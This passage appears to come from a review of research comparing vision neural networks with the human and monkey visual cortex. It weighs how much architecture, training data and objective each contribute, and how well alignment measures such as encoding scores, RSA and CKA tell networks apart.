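In an early study, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, Truzzi and Cusack (2020) compared AlexNet with and without training and concluded that architecture contributed more than learned weights to the match with inferior temporal cortex. Storrs and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, at least after fitting, when trained networks matched this region much better than untrained ones.

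Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) took the idea much further in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they built untrained convolutional networks, vision transformers and fully connected networks (in which every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next). They then gave the last layer orders of magnitude more random features and fitted linear maps from these features to brain responses.

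Widening helped all three kinds a little and convolutional networks a great deal. How close the best of them came to a trained AlexNet depended on the species and the region:

- In the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, some of them rivalled it.
- In early visual cortex in humans, they came close to it.
- In high-level ventral cortex in humans, they reached about 70% of its score.

The number of random features in the regression can't be the main reason for the convolutional networks' high scores, because fully connected networks and transformers with equally many features did much worse. Kazemian and colleagues also identified which parts of the convolutional design matter. When they shuffled the pixels so that each filter covered scattered points instead of a small patch, the scores fell and widening the network helped less. When they removed the nonlinearity, which sets negative activations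 to zero, the scores fell sharply and widening no longer helped.

In *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary on the study, Wang and Ponce (2025) agree that structure alone can help to explain the match, though this doesn't show that structure is enough. Structure alone falls furthest short in human high-level visual cortex, where the surveys had found that training images matter. *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* similarly reports that random-weight convolutional networks predict early regions well if they are complex enough, but don't predict late regions well.

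The random features of an untrained network can contain enough information to predict neural responses and still be nearly useless for telling objects apart. A linear classifier was far worse at recognising scenes when it used features from Kazemian and colleagues' best untrained network than when it used features from AlexNet. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, some networks had a fair neural score before training, but all had a behavioural score close to zero.

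*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) used RSA, without fitting, to compare networks with human fMRI data. In V1, an untrained convolutional network matched the brain better than the same design after ordinary training on small pictures in ten categories. In inferior temporal cortex, the networks' match to the brain was indistinguishable, although their classification accuracy ranged from chance to 75%. The correlations are very low (0.053 for the untrained network in V1), so this is weak evidence about what training adds in higher regions.

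*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* also describes a direct search for architectures, using an evolutionary method that keeps the convolutional designs that best match the brain. With random weights, the selected networks scored higher than pretrained classifiers on both regression and RSA. This shows how much architecture can contribute, but the networks still depend on a form of learning. The search used brain data to choose the architecture, much as fine-tuning uses it to choose the weights.

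### What the first thousand images add

Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, trained one 11-layer convolutional architecture with different learning methods and different numbers of images. This helps show how quickly learning adds to any advantage that a convolutional network's wiring gives it before training.

Each layer applies a fixed set of filters that detect edges at various angles, then mixes the results using learned weights. In the unsupervised version, these weights keep only the leading principal components of the filter responses to natural images. The layers learn one at a time, each from the output of the one below, without labels or any error signal from the top of the network. A hybrid version starts this way and then trains on ImageNet's labels.

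The researchers compared encoding scores in high-level ventral cortex, using the Natural Scenes Dataset. With only 1,000 images, one per ImageNet category, unsupervised learning gave much better predictions than the untrained network. The hybrid version did better still in the later layers, and beat a network trained on the same images with labels alone. With 10,000 images, the hybrid and label-trained networks scored about the same.

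Like the choice of architecture, the choice of learning method therefore matters when images are scarce and soon matters less as their number grows. The reason may also be similar, since an unsupervised first phase gives the network a sensible starting point that enough labels can also provide.

Passi and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise what the features stood for. Participants saw a group of pictures that strongly activated or suppressed one feature in the last layer, and had to say which of two other groups it resembled, so chance was 50%. They were right 87% of the time for the unsupervised network trained on 10,000 images, 68% for the untrained network, and 96% for a network trained on a million labelled images. When only the last layer was trained and the rest stayed random, accuracy was 60%, so the higher accuracy depends on learning at every stage.

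### When architecture comes out on top

The clearest result in favour of architecture comes from *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (Rajesh, Jacob and Arun, 2024). They argue that scores on natural photographs mix simple and complex features and can hide important differences. They tested 32 networks for 15 known properties of human perception or of neurons in the visual system, mostly with carefully controlled pictures. They conclude that architecture affects these properties more than training data or what they call the training regime, meaning the objective and some parts of the recipe.

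Each property gets a strength between −1 and 1. For example, people are more likely to confuse a picture with its left-right mirror image than with an upside-down copy. If $d_{\text{mirror}}$ and $d_{\text{upside-down}}$ are the distances between a network's representations of the original and each copy, the strength is

$$\frac{d_{\text{upside-down}} - d_{\text{mirror}}}{d_{\text{upside-down}} + d_{\text{mirror}}}$$

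It is 0.2 for distances of 0.6 and 0.4. A negative value would mean that the network has the opposite tendency to people. The table shows six of the properties.

| Property | In people or neurons | In networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror confusion | Left-right mirror images look more alike than upside-down ones | Present in every design |
| Weber's law | A difference in length counts in proportion to the lengths | Common in convolutional networks, absent from transformers trained on ImageNet |
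| Global advantage | Changes to the overall shape stand out more than changes to its small parts | Close to human level only in plain vision transformers |
| Occlusion | A partly hidden object looks complete | Slightly more common in convolutional networks, far below human level |
| Thatcher effect | Altered features stand out more in an upright face than in an inverted one | Present in networks trained on faces |
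| Relative size | Some neurons respond to the relative size of an object's parts | Almost always absent |

Rajesh and colleagues selected groups of pretrained networks to study each factor. They tested architecture with fourteen designs trained on ImageNet's labels, and training data with nine networks trained on objects, scenes or faces. For the training regime, they compared a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each trained in four ways: with ordinary labels, with two self-supervised methods, and with adversarial training, which adds small misleading changes to the images so that the network learns to resist them.

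The researchers then represented each network's strengths as a point in space and looked at which networks lay close together. In the comparison of training regimes, the ResNet-50s grouped together and so did the transformers, regardless of how they were trained. This is good evidence that the grouping reflects architecture, because both architectures were trained in all four ways. Networks trained on objects and scenes also tended to group by architecture, but those trained on faces lay apart from them.

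Rajesh and colleagues calculated how well each factor separates the 32 networks into groups, by comparing the spread within groups with the distance between them, and architecture scored highest. But 26 of the networks were trained on ImageNet, so grouping by training data puts nearly every architecture into one large, loose group. Grouping by training regime has the same problem, because 26 networks used ordinary supervised learning. Both factors would get a low score even if they had strong effects.

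The architecture groups also differ in how they were trained. ConvNeXt, Swin and DeiT used newer training recipes than VGG or ResNet, and DeiT learned partly by imitating a convolutional network. Rajesh and colleagues mention this imitation as a reason why DeiT resembles convolutional networks in their tests, which would make the resemblance an effect of training rather than architecture. Similarly, the comparison of training data is affected by differences in architecture. The convolutional networks trained on objects and scenes were a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet, while those trained on faces were versions of FaceNet, a network designed for face recognition.

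The choice of properties affects the ranking of factors at least as much as the choice of networks does. Properties that nearly all networks have, or nearly all lack, can't distinguish one factor from another, so the ranking depends on the few that vary. Architecture had the largest effect on Weber's law, global advantage, and two tests of whether units selective for one kind of pattern are also selective for another. These properties concern how a network combines information from different parts of an image or divides information among its units, and architecture directly affects both. The Thatcher effect instead depends on experience with upright faces. Training data would probably rank higher if the list included more properties that depend on experience, such as recognising familiar people or reading words.

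Properties that seem specific to one architecture can change with training. No transformer trained on ImageNet followed Weber's law, but transformers trained on scenes or faces did. The transformer trained on scenes came closest to the human value of all the networks compared. Convolutional networks trained on scenes or faces lacked the occlusion effects found in those trained on objects.

Rajesh and colleagues also combined the properties into one score for closeness to the brain, with an extra penalty for properties that go in the wrong direction. They caution against using it as a target, partly because the size of the penalty is arbitrary. Networks with a similar pattern of properties can still differ in how close they are to the brain by this score. The 14 designs trained on ImageNet's labels range from 0.101 to 0.139, and a single design, the vision transformer ViT-B, covers a wider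 range when only its training changes.

| Training of ViT-B | Score | Rank among 32 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, scenes (Places365) | 0.138 | 3 |
| DINO, ImageNet | 0.136 | 4 |
| Labels, ImageNet | 0.131 | 9 |
| MoCo, ImageNet | 0.107 | 26 |
| Labels with adversarial training, ImageNet | 0.092 | 32 |

The same changes affect ResNet-50 less, whose scores range from 0.113 to 0.132. Architecture therefore affects both which brain-like properties a network is likely to have and how much its similarity to the brain depends on training.

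## Whether the measures can tell networks apart

Trained networks of very different designs often get nearly the same encoding score against brain recordings. Either architecture matters little, or the scores miss real differences. Researchers have tested the second possibility by using cases where they know the right answer and by adding stricter tests to the usual scores. They found that encoding scores do hide differences, including effects of training as well as architecture.

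### How fitting can hide a difference

Two networks can get the same encoding score even if they arrange the same pictures differently. For example, two invented networks, A and B, have two activations each and are shown a ginger cat, a grey dog, a red candelabra and a grey table. In both networks, the first activation responds to animals and the second to bright colours, but the strengths of these responses differ between the networks. The brain region they are compared with has two voxels, which respond exactly as Network A's activations do.

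| Picture | Network A | Network B | Voxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginger cat | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Grey dog | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Red candelabra | 0, 1 | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Grey table | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both networks can predict the voxels perfectly. For Network B, the regression only has to multiply the first activation by 3 and the second by one third. (A ridge penalty would make B's predictions slightly worse, because B needs a larger weight.)

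RSA gives a different result. If dissimilarity is the straight-line distance between two lists, the cat is 1 away from the dog and 3 away from the candelabra in both Network A and the brain. In Network B, the cat is 3 away from the dog and 1 away from the candelabra. The rank correlation with the brain's dissimilarity table is 1 for Network A and about 0.5 for Network B.

The encoding score won't detect a change of architecture that alters only the proportions of a network's features, but it can detect one that alters what information a layer contains.

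*Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing* compares networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input, some of which arrange the compressed code in levels. Networks with and without levels predicted neurons in the monkey motion area MT about equally well, but individual MT neurons corresponded more closely to individual numbers in the code when the network had levels. The encoding score did not reflect this effect of architecture, although it did vary with the training objective.

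### Networks in place of brains

Researchers can't check whether the network that scores best against a real brain has the right architecture. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) therefore replaced the brain with networks of known architecture. The six were AlexNet, VGG-11, ResNet-18, the recurrent CORnet-S, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. With each in turn as the target, the researchers sampled 3,000 activations from each of its layers and tested how well all six candidates predicted them for 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects. The candidate with the target's architecture usually had different random starting weights, but it should still have scored highest.

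With the encoding score, the candidate with the same design as the target scored highest for most layers, but a different design scored higher for several layers of VGG-11, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S. For some layers of ResNet-18, CORnet-S scored highest, which would lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the target had recurrent connections. These errors occurred under ideal conditions, with no measurement noise and the correct design always among the candidates.

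Han and colleagues also tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which involves no fitting. The right design always scored highest, though sometimes by a small margin. The margins grew when they used all of a layer's activations instead of 3,000. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that CKA and RSA are formally equivalent when RSA also subtracts the average response.

Both measures were worse at telling architectures apart with textures and noise than with objects or photographs. Brain-Score's tests for V1 and V2 use textures of this kind, so they may also be poor at distinguishing architectures. But the texture set had only 135 pictures, compared with about 3,000 in each of the other sets, which may account for some of the difference.

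The broader question in the surveys is whether convolutional networks or transformers match the brain better. To simulate that comparison, Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three target networks, leaving out the target's exact design. In up to seven layers of a target, the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly, and the scores of individual networks from the two groups overlapped in almost every layer. If a study compares only one convolutional network with one transformer, the result could therefore favor either type, depending on which two networks it uses.

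The encoding score can still reveal an architecture effect if the design changes the features enough. On Brain-Score's macaque recordings, trained networks had very similar scores in V2, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, with a standard deviation below 0.03. In V1, networks with built-in properties of V1 neurons did significantly better than the rest. The score may reveal little more about ordinary designs, since AlexNet predicted the brain at least as well as it predicted another AlexNet.

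Linear probes fitted to similarity judgments have the same weakness. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* describes a test with 20 networks, each first fitted to human choices on THINGS. The researchers used one network at a time to generate artificial choices, as variable as those of real people, and then fitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch. The network that had generated the choices predicted them best less than half the time with 100,000 choices, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million.

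In a larger set of 30 networks, the best-scoring network had the right kind of training (with labels, without labels or with captions) in 73.7% of cases and the right kind of architecture (convolutional or transformer) in 70.3%. Random guessing would be right a third of the time for training and half the time for architecture, so the probe obscured differences in architecture more than differences in training. Less flexible transformations made the right network easier to identify but predicted human choices less well.

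CLIP's ResNet-50 was the most frequent wrong winner. This weakens CLIP's high probed scores as evidence that its representations are human-like, but perhaps only slightly, because all the artificial choices came from networks adjusted to agree with people, and CLIP's ResNet-50 was already among the closest to people before any adjustment.

### Differences behind tied scores

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched about 1,100 three-second videos. The best-scoring networks had little in common. They included the video network V-JEPA 2, CLIP networks built on a ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer, and a transformer that learns three-dimensional structure from several views of a scene. For most of the 19 visual regions, several networks were statistically tied with the best one.

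The researchers also compared these scores with the match between two people's brains. This standard comes from *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a brain-like network should match a brain as well as another brain does. On the encoding score, the best networks reached or passed this level in almost every region. The comparison favours the networks, however, because the other person's recordings are noisy and a network's activations are not. On RSA, the networks showed no sign of having reached this level.

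Höfling and colleagues then added a test of how regions relate to one another. They compared one person's V1 with each of the 19 regions in another person's brain. The resulting 19 RSA scores are V1's *alignment pattern*. They computed the same kind of pattern for the network layer that best matched V1, and correlated the two. A layer that really resembles V1 should match nearby stages of vision well and distant ones poorly. A layer that matches every region moderately well could have the same score for V1 but a very different pattern.

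The patterns were very similar from person to person, and no network matched them as closely. Networks with tied scores often had clearly different patterns. V-JEPA 2 had the highest scores overall but matched the human patterns poorly in most regions. Höfling and colleagues found that, in most regions, few networks were among the best on both score and pattern.

So the standard scores didn't show real differences between the networks. But V-JEPA 2 and CLIP differ in architecture, training data and objective, so we can't tell from the patterns which of these was responsible.

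In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training separately. They used recordings from V1 to V4 and 515 photographs that all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset had seen at least three times. They predicted one half of a person's repeated responses from the other half to find the patterns of activity across voxels that recur reliably, then checked which of these patterns a network could reproduce.

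Let $u$ be one reliable pattern, written as a list of voxel values and scaled to length 1. Let the columns of $Q$ be the independent patterns that make up the network's predictions, also of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The share of $u$ that the network recovers is

$$\lVert Q^\top u \rVert^2$$

With two voxels, $u$ might be (0.8, 0.6). If the network's predictions vary only in the first voxel, $Q$ is the single column (1, 0) and the share is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. If they can vary independently in both voxels, the share is 1. Predictions from another person's brain recovered 96% of the most reliable pattern and a weighted average of 87% across the ten most reliable patterns.

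Nakamura and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of two ResNets, a VGG-16 and a vision transformer. In 29 comparisons, the two versions of a network predicted the brain almost equally well, with correlations that differed by no more than 0.01. Yet in 23 of these comparisons, the difference in how much the two versions recovered was larger than the difference in 90% of equally accurate pairs of human brains. The trained version recovered more in 21 of the 23.

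This may help explain why untrained networks did about as well as trained ones in early visual cortex in Konkle and Alvarez's experiments, since the encoding score can hide what training adds there. Nakamura and colleagues did not test high-level visual cortex, so their result doesn't extend to it. The result also provides little evidence about whether one trained architecture is better than another.

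Measures can also hide differences in training when every network is fully trained. Yang, Gee and Shi (2024), in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, used vision transformers trained in different ways to predict brain responses from three people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Their method learns which layers are most useful for predicting each voxel. They then used a *hierarchy slope* to measure how well the order of the chosen layers follows the order of the brain regions. They gave V1 the value 0, V2 and V3 0.33, a scene region 0.66 and a body region 1. The hierarchy slope is the slope of a line relating these values to the depth of the chosen layers, which runs from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last. It is 1 if the method chooses only the first layer for V1, only the last for the body region, and proportional depths for the regions in between.

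The table shows 12-layer transformers of the same size. The encoding score is the share of variance explained, with no correction for noise.

| Training | Encoding score | Hierarchy slope |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (images and captions) | 0.131 | 0.50 |
| DINOv2 (no labels) | 0.128 | 0.41 |
| MAE (filling in hidden parts) | 0.128 | 0.32 |
| MoCo v3 (contrastive) | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet labels | 0.121 | 0.39 |
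| SAM (outlining objects) | 0.111 | 0.15 |

CLIP and MAE have nearly equal encoding scores, but CLIP's layers follow the order of the brain regions much more closely. The two networks differ in both training data and objective, so the table shows the effect of training as a whole. Size also affects the slope more than the score. The largest DINOv2 network scored 0.123, close to the 0.128 for the version in the table, but its slope was only 0.16.

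### How rankings depend on the measure

A network that ranks high on one measure may rank low on another. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared the rankings of 80 networks on 69 Brain-Score tests. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.198. In a smaller comparison of 42 networks, odd-one-out accuracy agreed more with the V1 tests than with tests of inferotemporal cortex or other tests of behaviour. This is surprising because odd-one-out accuracy depends so much on meaning.

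A network's rank also depends on how the tests are combined. Brain-Score averages its neural and behavioural scores, and the behavioural ones vary more, so they largely determine the order. The two networks with the best overall scores ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural tests. Some of the disagreement between tests probably comes from small errors, which are enough to change the order when many networks score almost the same.

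Measures also differ in how well they separate one family of networks from another. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, compared 35 ImageNet-trained networks with one another, with no brain data involved. They sorted them into six families by architecture and by whether training used labels, then calculated

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}})/2}}$$

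Here $\mu$ is the average similarity of two networks from the same family (within) or from different families (between), and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of those similarities. A high $d'$ means the families are easy to tell apart.

| Measure | What it adjusts before comparing two networks | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Nothing | 3.95 |
| Soft matching | Pairs up similar activations | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotates or reflects the whole representation | 3.03 |
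| Linear regression | Weights and mixes activations freely | 2.02 |

More freedom in the fit made the families harder to separate. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern but suggests that the families may actually be more alike in the information a linear map can extract than in how they arrange that information. If so, a tie on the encoding score would reflect a real similarity.

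RSA easily distinguishes the families, yet CLIP's ResNet-50 and one of its transformers were both among the best matches to the brain in Höfling and colleagues' study. Two architectures may differ from the brain in different ways but by similar amounts, just as two towns can be far from each other and equally far from a third. They may therefore tie even when the measure can tell them apart.

*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* warns that any two systems that classify objects can easily get a high RSA score, and that networks with such scores still fail to account for most psychological experiments on vision. Acosta, Conwell and colleagues judged measures by how well they reflect the anatomy of the cortex. First-order measures, which compare responses directly instead of comparing tables of similarities as RSA does, worked best.

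### Which conclusions survive a change of measure

The effect of very different training images appears both with and without fitting. Höfling and colleagues included 26 ResNet-50s trained on four million pictures of indoor scenes, and these scored lower than all the other networks. Their architecture can't be the reason, because the higher-scoring networks included other ResNet-50s. A single badly chosen objective can't be the reason either, because the 26 networks had learned a wide range of tasks.

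The benefit of simply using more images is less certain. It appears in encoding scores and probed odd-one-out accuracy, but not consistently in raw odd-one-out accuracy, and not in the measure of category leanings in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. On that measure, among 43 networks trained on ImageNet, those that classified ImageNet pictures better tended to match monkeys' brains less well, with a correlation of −0.70.

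The finding that the training objective can matter also holds across measures, but the size of the effect and the ranking of objectives often change with the measure. After probing, contrastive networks kept their lead, but networks trained with label smoothing lost most of their disadvantage. Networks trained on broad labels matched visual cortex better on RSA but not on the encoding score.

After training on plenty of images, convolutional networks and transformers can match human vision about equally well on encoding scores, on RSA and, in the case of CLIP, on raw odd-one-out accuracy. Architecture still noticeably affects a network's representations. Wu and colleagues could separate the families easily, and Rajesh and colleagues found that architecture affected several specific properties of perception. Evidence that these differences bring one architecture closer to people than another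 is mostly missing. The study of area MT comes nearest to providing it, but it concerns monkeys and motion. Testing this for human object vision would require comparing networks with the same training and different architectures on a measure stricter than an encoding score.

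## Why networks of different design arrive at similar representations

Networks with very different architectures may match human vision about equally well because they learn some of the same features, which human vision also has. Alternatively, a few strong features may dominate the scores and hide what else the networks compute. There is evidence for both explanations.

### The dimensions that networks share

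Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for parts of a representation that recur across networks and tested whether the brain has them as well. They split each layer's activations into principal components and gave every component two scores, using 872 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. *Universality* is how well a linear map from another network's activations predicts the component, taking the median over all the other networks in the set. *Brain similarity* is how well a linear map from a person's fMRI responses predicts it, averaged over eight people. (An encoding score works the other way round.)

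One set of networks contained 19 architectures trained on ImageNet's labels, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers. Another contained nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks, such as classifying objects and solving jigsaw puzzles. Most components in both sets were specific to one network and bore little relation to the brain, but a small number scored very high both on how widely networks shared them and on how closely they matched the brain. The rank correlation between these two scores was 0.65 for the varied architectures and 0.68 for the varied tasks. Hardly any components were brain-like but rare among networks, whereas many should be if the match with the brain came from a particular architecture or task.

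Universal components also tend to have the most variance, which explains part of the correlation. When Chen and Bonner controlled for each component's rank by variance, the correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.32. The similarity to the brain also depends on learning. Twenty untrained ResNet-18s shared some components, but these were much less brain-like than the components that trained networks share.

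Chen and Bonner then kept only the ten or five most universal components of each trained network and compared them with visual cortex using RSA. The scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. The networks still differed in how well they matched the brain, and Chen and Bonner don't claim that design is irrelevant. The networks within each set had also learned from similar images, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of training data.

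### What 162 networks have in common

Mahner and colleagues used a much larger set of 162 networks to find out what the shared dimensions contain and what produces them. They ran 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 for each object, through every network and calculated how similar its penultimate layer's responses to each pair were. They then gave each photograph 50 non-negative numbers, chosen so that

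$$S_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{50} w_{ik}\, w_{jk}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of photographs $i$ and $j$, and $w_{ik}$ is the value of photograph $i$ on dimension $k$. Two photographs are similar if they have high values on the same dimensions. Since no value is negative, one dimension can't cancel out another, which makes the dimensions easier to interpret.

Mahner and colleagues scored universality by pairing the 50 dimensions of one network with the 50 of another so that the total agreement was as high as possible. The agreement of a pair is the squared cosine similarity between the two dimensions' values across all the photographs. For example, a dimension with the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for a cat, a dog and a lamp has an agreement of 0.98 with a dimension whose values are 0.8, 0.9 and 0, but only 0.03 with one whose values are 0.1, 0 and 0.9. A dimension's universality is its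 average agreement with its partners in the 161 other networks, corrected for the agreement that remains when the photographs are shuffled.

The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost zero and 0.54. Repeated decompositions of the same network typically agree at 0.84, so even the most universal dimension is far from identical across networks. Mahner and colleagues also showed people the top photographs for 1,059 dimensions and asked what they had in common. People found neither a shared meaning nor a shared appearance in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. They saw a shared meaning in 80% of the most universal dimensions, sometimes along with a shared appearance.

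Networks with higher average universality better predicted recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex (correlation 0.74) and human odd-one-out choices (0.76). A few groups of unusual networks could produce much of such a correlation, so comparing dimensions within each network gives more convincing evidence. On average, the more universal half of a network's dimensions predicted 42% of human choices and the less universal half 37%, with chance at 33%. The more universal half also predicted the macaque recordings better.

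Making networks more human-like also tends to make them more universal. Universality rose in eight of nine networks after AligNet training, as did the accuracy of their predictions of cortex and behaviour. But AligNet's students are all trained to match one teacher, so some of the increase may come from the teacher's other features.

### Whether design or training produces the shared dimensions

Mahner and colleagues conclude that universality is not explained by architecture, objective or training data. This seems to conflict with the evidence that data and objective affect alignment, because universality and alignment are correlated. The table shows their main comparisons. The effect size estimates how much of the variation in universality is associated with the factor, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

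| What differed | Networks | Effect size | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, with ImageNet labels | 64 | 0.07 | No |
| Task, among ResNet-50s from Taskonomy | 23 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Images alone, captions or both (SLIP) | 9 | 0.38 | No |

The non-significant result for architecture is only weak evidence that architecture has no effect. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.29, so architecture might explain none of the variation or more than a quarter of it. The reported p-value of 0.33 is corrected for the five comparisons that Mahner and colleagues had planned. Without that correction, it would be about 0.07.

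The objective clearly mattered among the Taskonomy networks, which all learned from the same pictures of indoor scenes. Networks trained to classify objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on tasks about three-dimensional structure, and then those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise. But even the classification networks scored only about 0.12 on average, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 networks. Mahner and colleagues attribute the low scores to the narrow tasks. The indoor pictures may be another reason, since the lowest-scoring networks in Höfling and colleagues' study also learned from indoor scenes.

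Most comparisons of training data used similar collections. Networks trained on ImageNet and ImageNet-21K did not differ, and seven CLIP transformers trained on different web collections had unusually similar scores. In a separate comparison, four networks had the same architecture and objective, but their training data differed more. The one trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half as much as those trained on varied objects (0.102 to 0.106).

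The conflict is therefore smaller than the conclusion implies. Training does change universality when the tasks or images differ enough, and the estimated effects of the objective are larger than that of architecture, although the SLIP estimate is based on only nine networks. Universality, with a correlation of 0.74, accounts for about 55% of the variation in how well networks predict macaque cortex, so other factors could also have a substantial influence on alignment.

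### One picture of the world

If very different networks learn the same dimensions, the reason may lie in the world that their images show. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They propose three pressures towards it:

- Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve one, so training on more tasks and data leaves fewer options.
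- Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best solution, whatever their architecture.
- Networks tend to find simple solutions, which stops large ones from settling on needlessly complicated and different ones.

For one family of objectives, they also derive what the shared representation would be. The network sees pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from those drawn at random. In an idealised world, training ends with

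$$f(x_a) \cdot f(x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

where $f(x)$ is the representation of observation $x$ and $c$ is a constant. If a dog bowl is eight times as likely near a dog as it is in general, their similarity is $\log 8 \approx 2.1$ plus the constant. For a dog and an anchor that occur together no more often than chance, it is just the constant. Nothing in the formula depends on the architecture, provided that the network is flexible enough to reach this solution. The derivation assumes that every observation identifies exactly one event, which real photographs and captions don't do.

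The hypothesis predicts that networks with different architectures will develop more similar representations as they learn more. Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision networks and found that those able to solve more visual tasks had representations more similar to one another. Gokce and Schrimpf's results also fit the hypothesis, because the differences between architectures in how well they predicted brain responses mostly closed as the training sets grew. The effect of training on a narrow range of images fits too, since a network trained only on faces learns different regularities. Huh and colleagues expect special-purpose systems not to converge.

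Other results fit less well with the idea that networks converge as they become more capable. Mahner and colleagues found practically no correlation between a network's universality and its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or parameter count (0.08). Their measure compares each network with all the others, including weak ones, so strong networks could still be converging on one another. It is harder to explain why better classifiers in Muttenthaler and colleagues' survey hardly matched human similarity judgments any better. Networks might be converging on something that differs from human vision, or ImageNet accuracy may be too narrow a test of capability.

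### Shared neighbours or shared distances

Much of the evidence for convergence comes from comparing how image networks represent pictures with how language models represent the captions. Huh and colleagues measured the fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both systems. Better language models shared more neighbours with image networks, but the fraction reached only 0.16.

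*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can look more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Wider layers raise the score expected by chance on measures such as CKA that compare whole similarity tables. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best-matching pair scores higher by chance. Going from 12 to 48 layers in both networks raises the number of pairs from 144 to 2,304.

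To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This gave a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated representations seldom exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

The correction turns a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 into 0.20. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but that there is little evidence that they agree on the distances.

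This conclusion is still in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction itself can remove the trend in CKA when it is applied to the best of many layers. At a fixed middle or final layer, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. The result for neighbours is also uncertain, because *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the trend became much weaker with a million items instead of 1,024. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this weakening to the change in scale, since the ten nearest of a million items are much closer than the ten nearest of a thousand, so the test depends on finer distinctions.

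The dispute is mostly about images and language, so it bears only indirectly on whether two image networks agree. Wide layers are also unlikely to explain the match Chen and Bonner found with the brain, because the match remained when they reduced each network to five or ten components. They chose the best layer on one set of images and scored it on another, which guards against choosing a layer that scored well by chance.

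### When easy features dominate the scores

Networks with similar scores may perform different computations. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on small networks with exactly known tasks. Each network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and learned two tasks at once. The easy task was to report the value of one input, and the hard task was to say whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks mastered both, but in the layer just before the output, the feature for the easy task accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the feature for the hard task for about 5%.

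RSA was misleading as a result. A network that had learned both tasks looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy task, and very different from one that had learned only the hard task. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to one another. This is partly because networks learn easy features first, and partly because there are several ways to represent a hard feature.

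Lampinen and colleagues suggest this might help explain why architectures differ so little in how well they match the brain. If every network's strongest features are the easy ones, the scores will mostly reflect those features. Differences between architectures should then appear in tests aimed at weaker features, and some do. Rajesh and colleagues found clear architecture effects with pictures designed to test specific properties, and Höfling and colleagues found differences between networks whose encoding scores were tied.

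The explanation would also account for why RSA needs so few of Chen and Bonner's components. RSA gives little weight to features with low variance, so this result doesn't show that the brain and networks have only ten dimensions in common. However, RSA was the best of Wu and colleagues' measures at distinguishing families of networks, so the strong features can't be the same in every architecture. The objective can change them too, as Mehta and Bonner's broad labels did.

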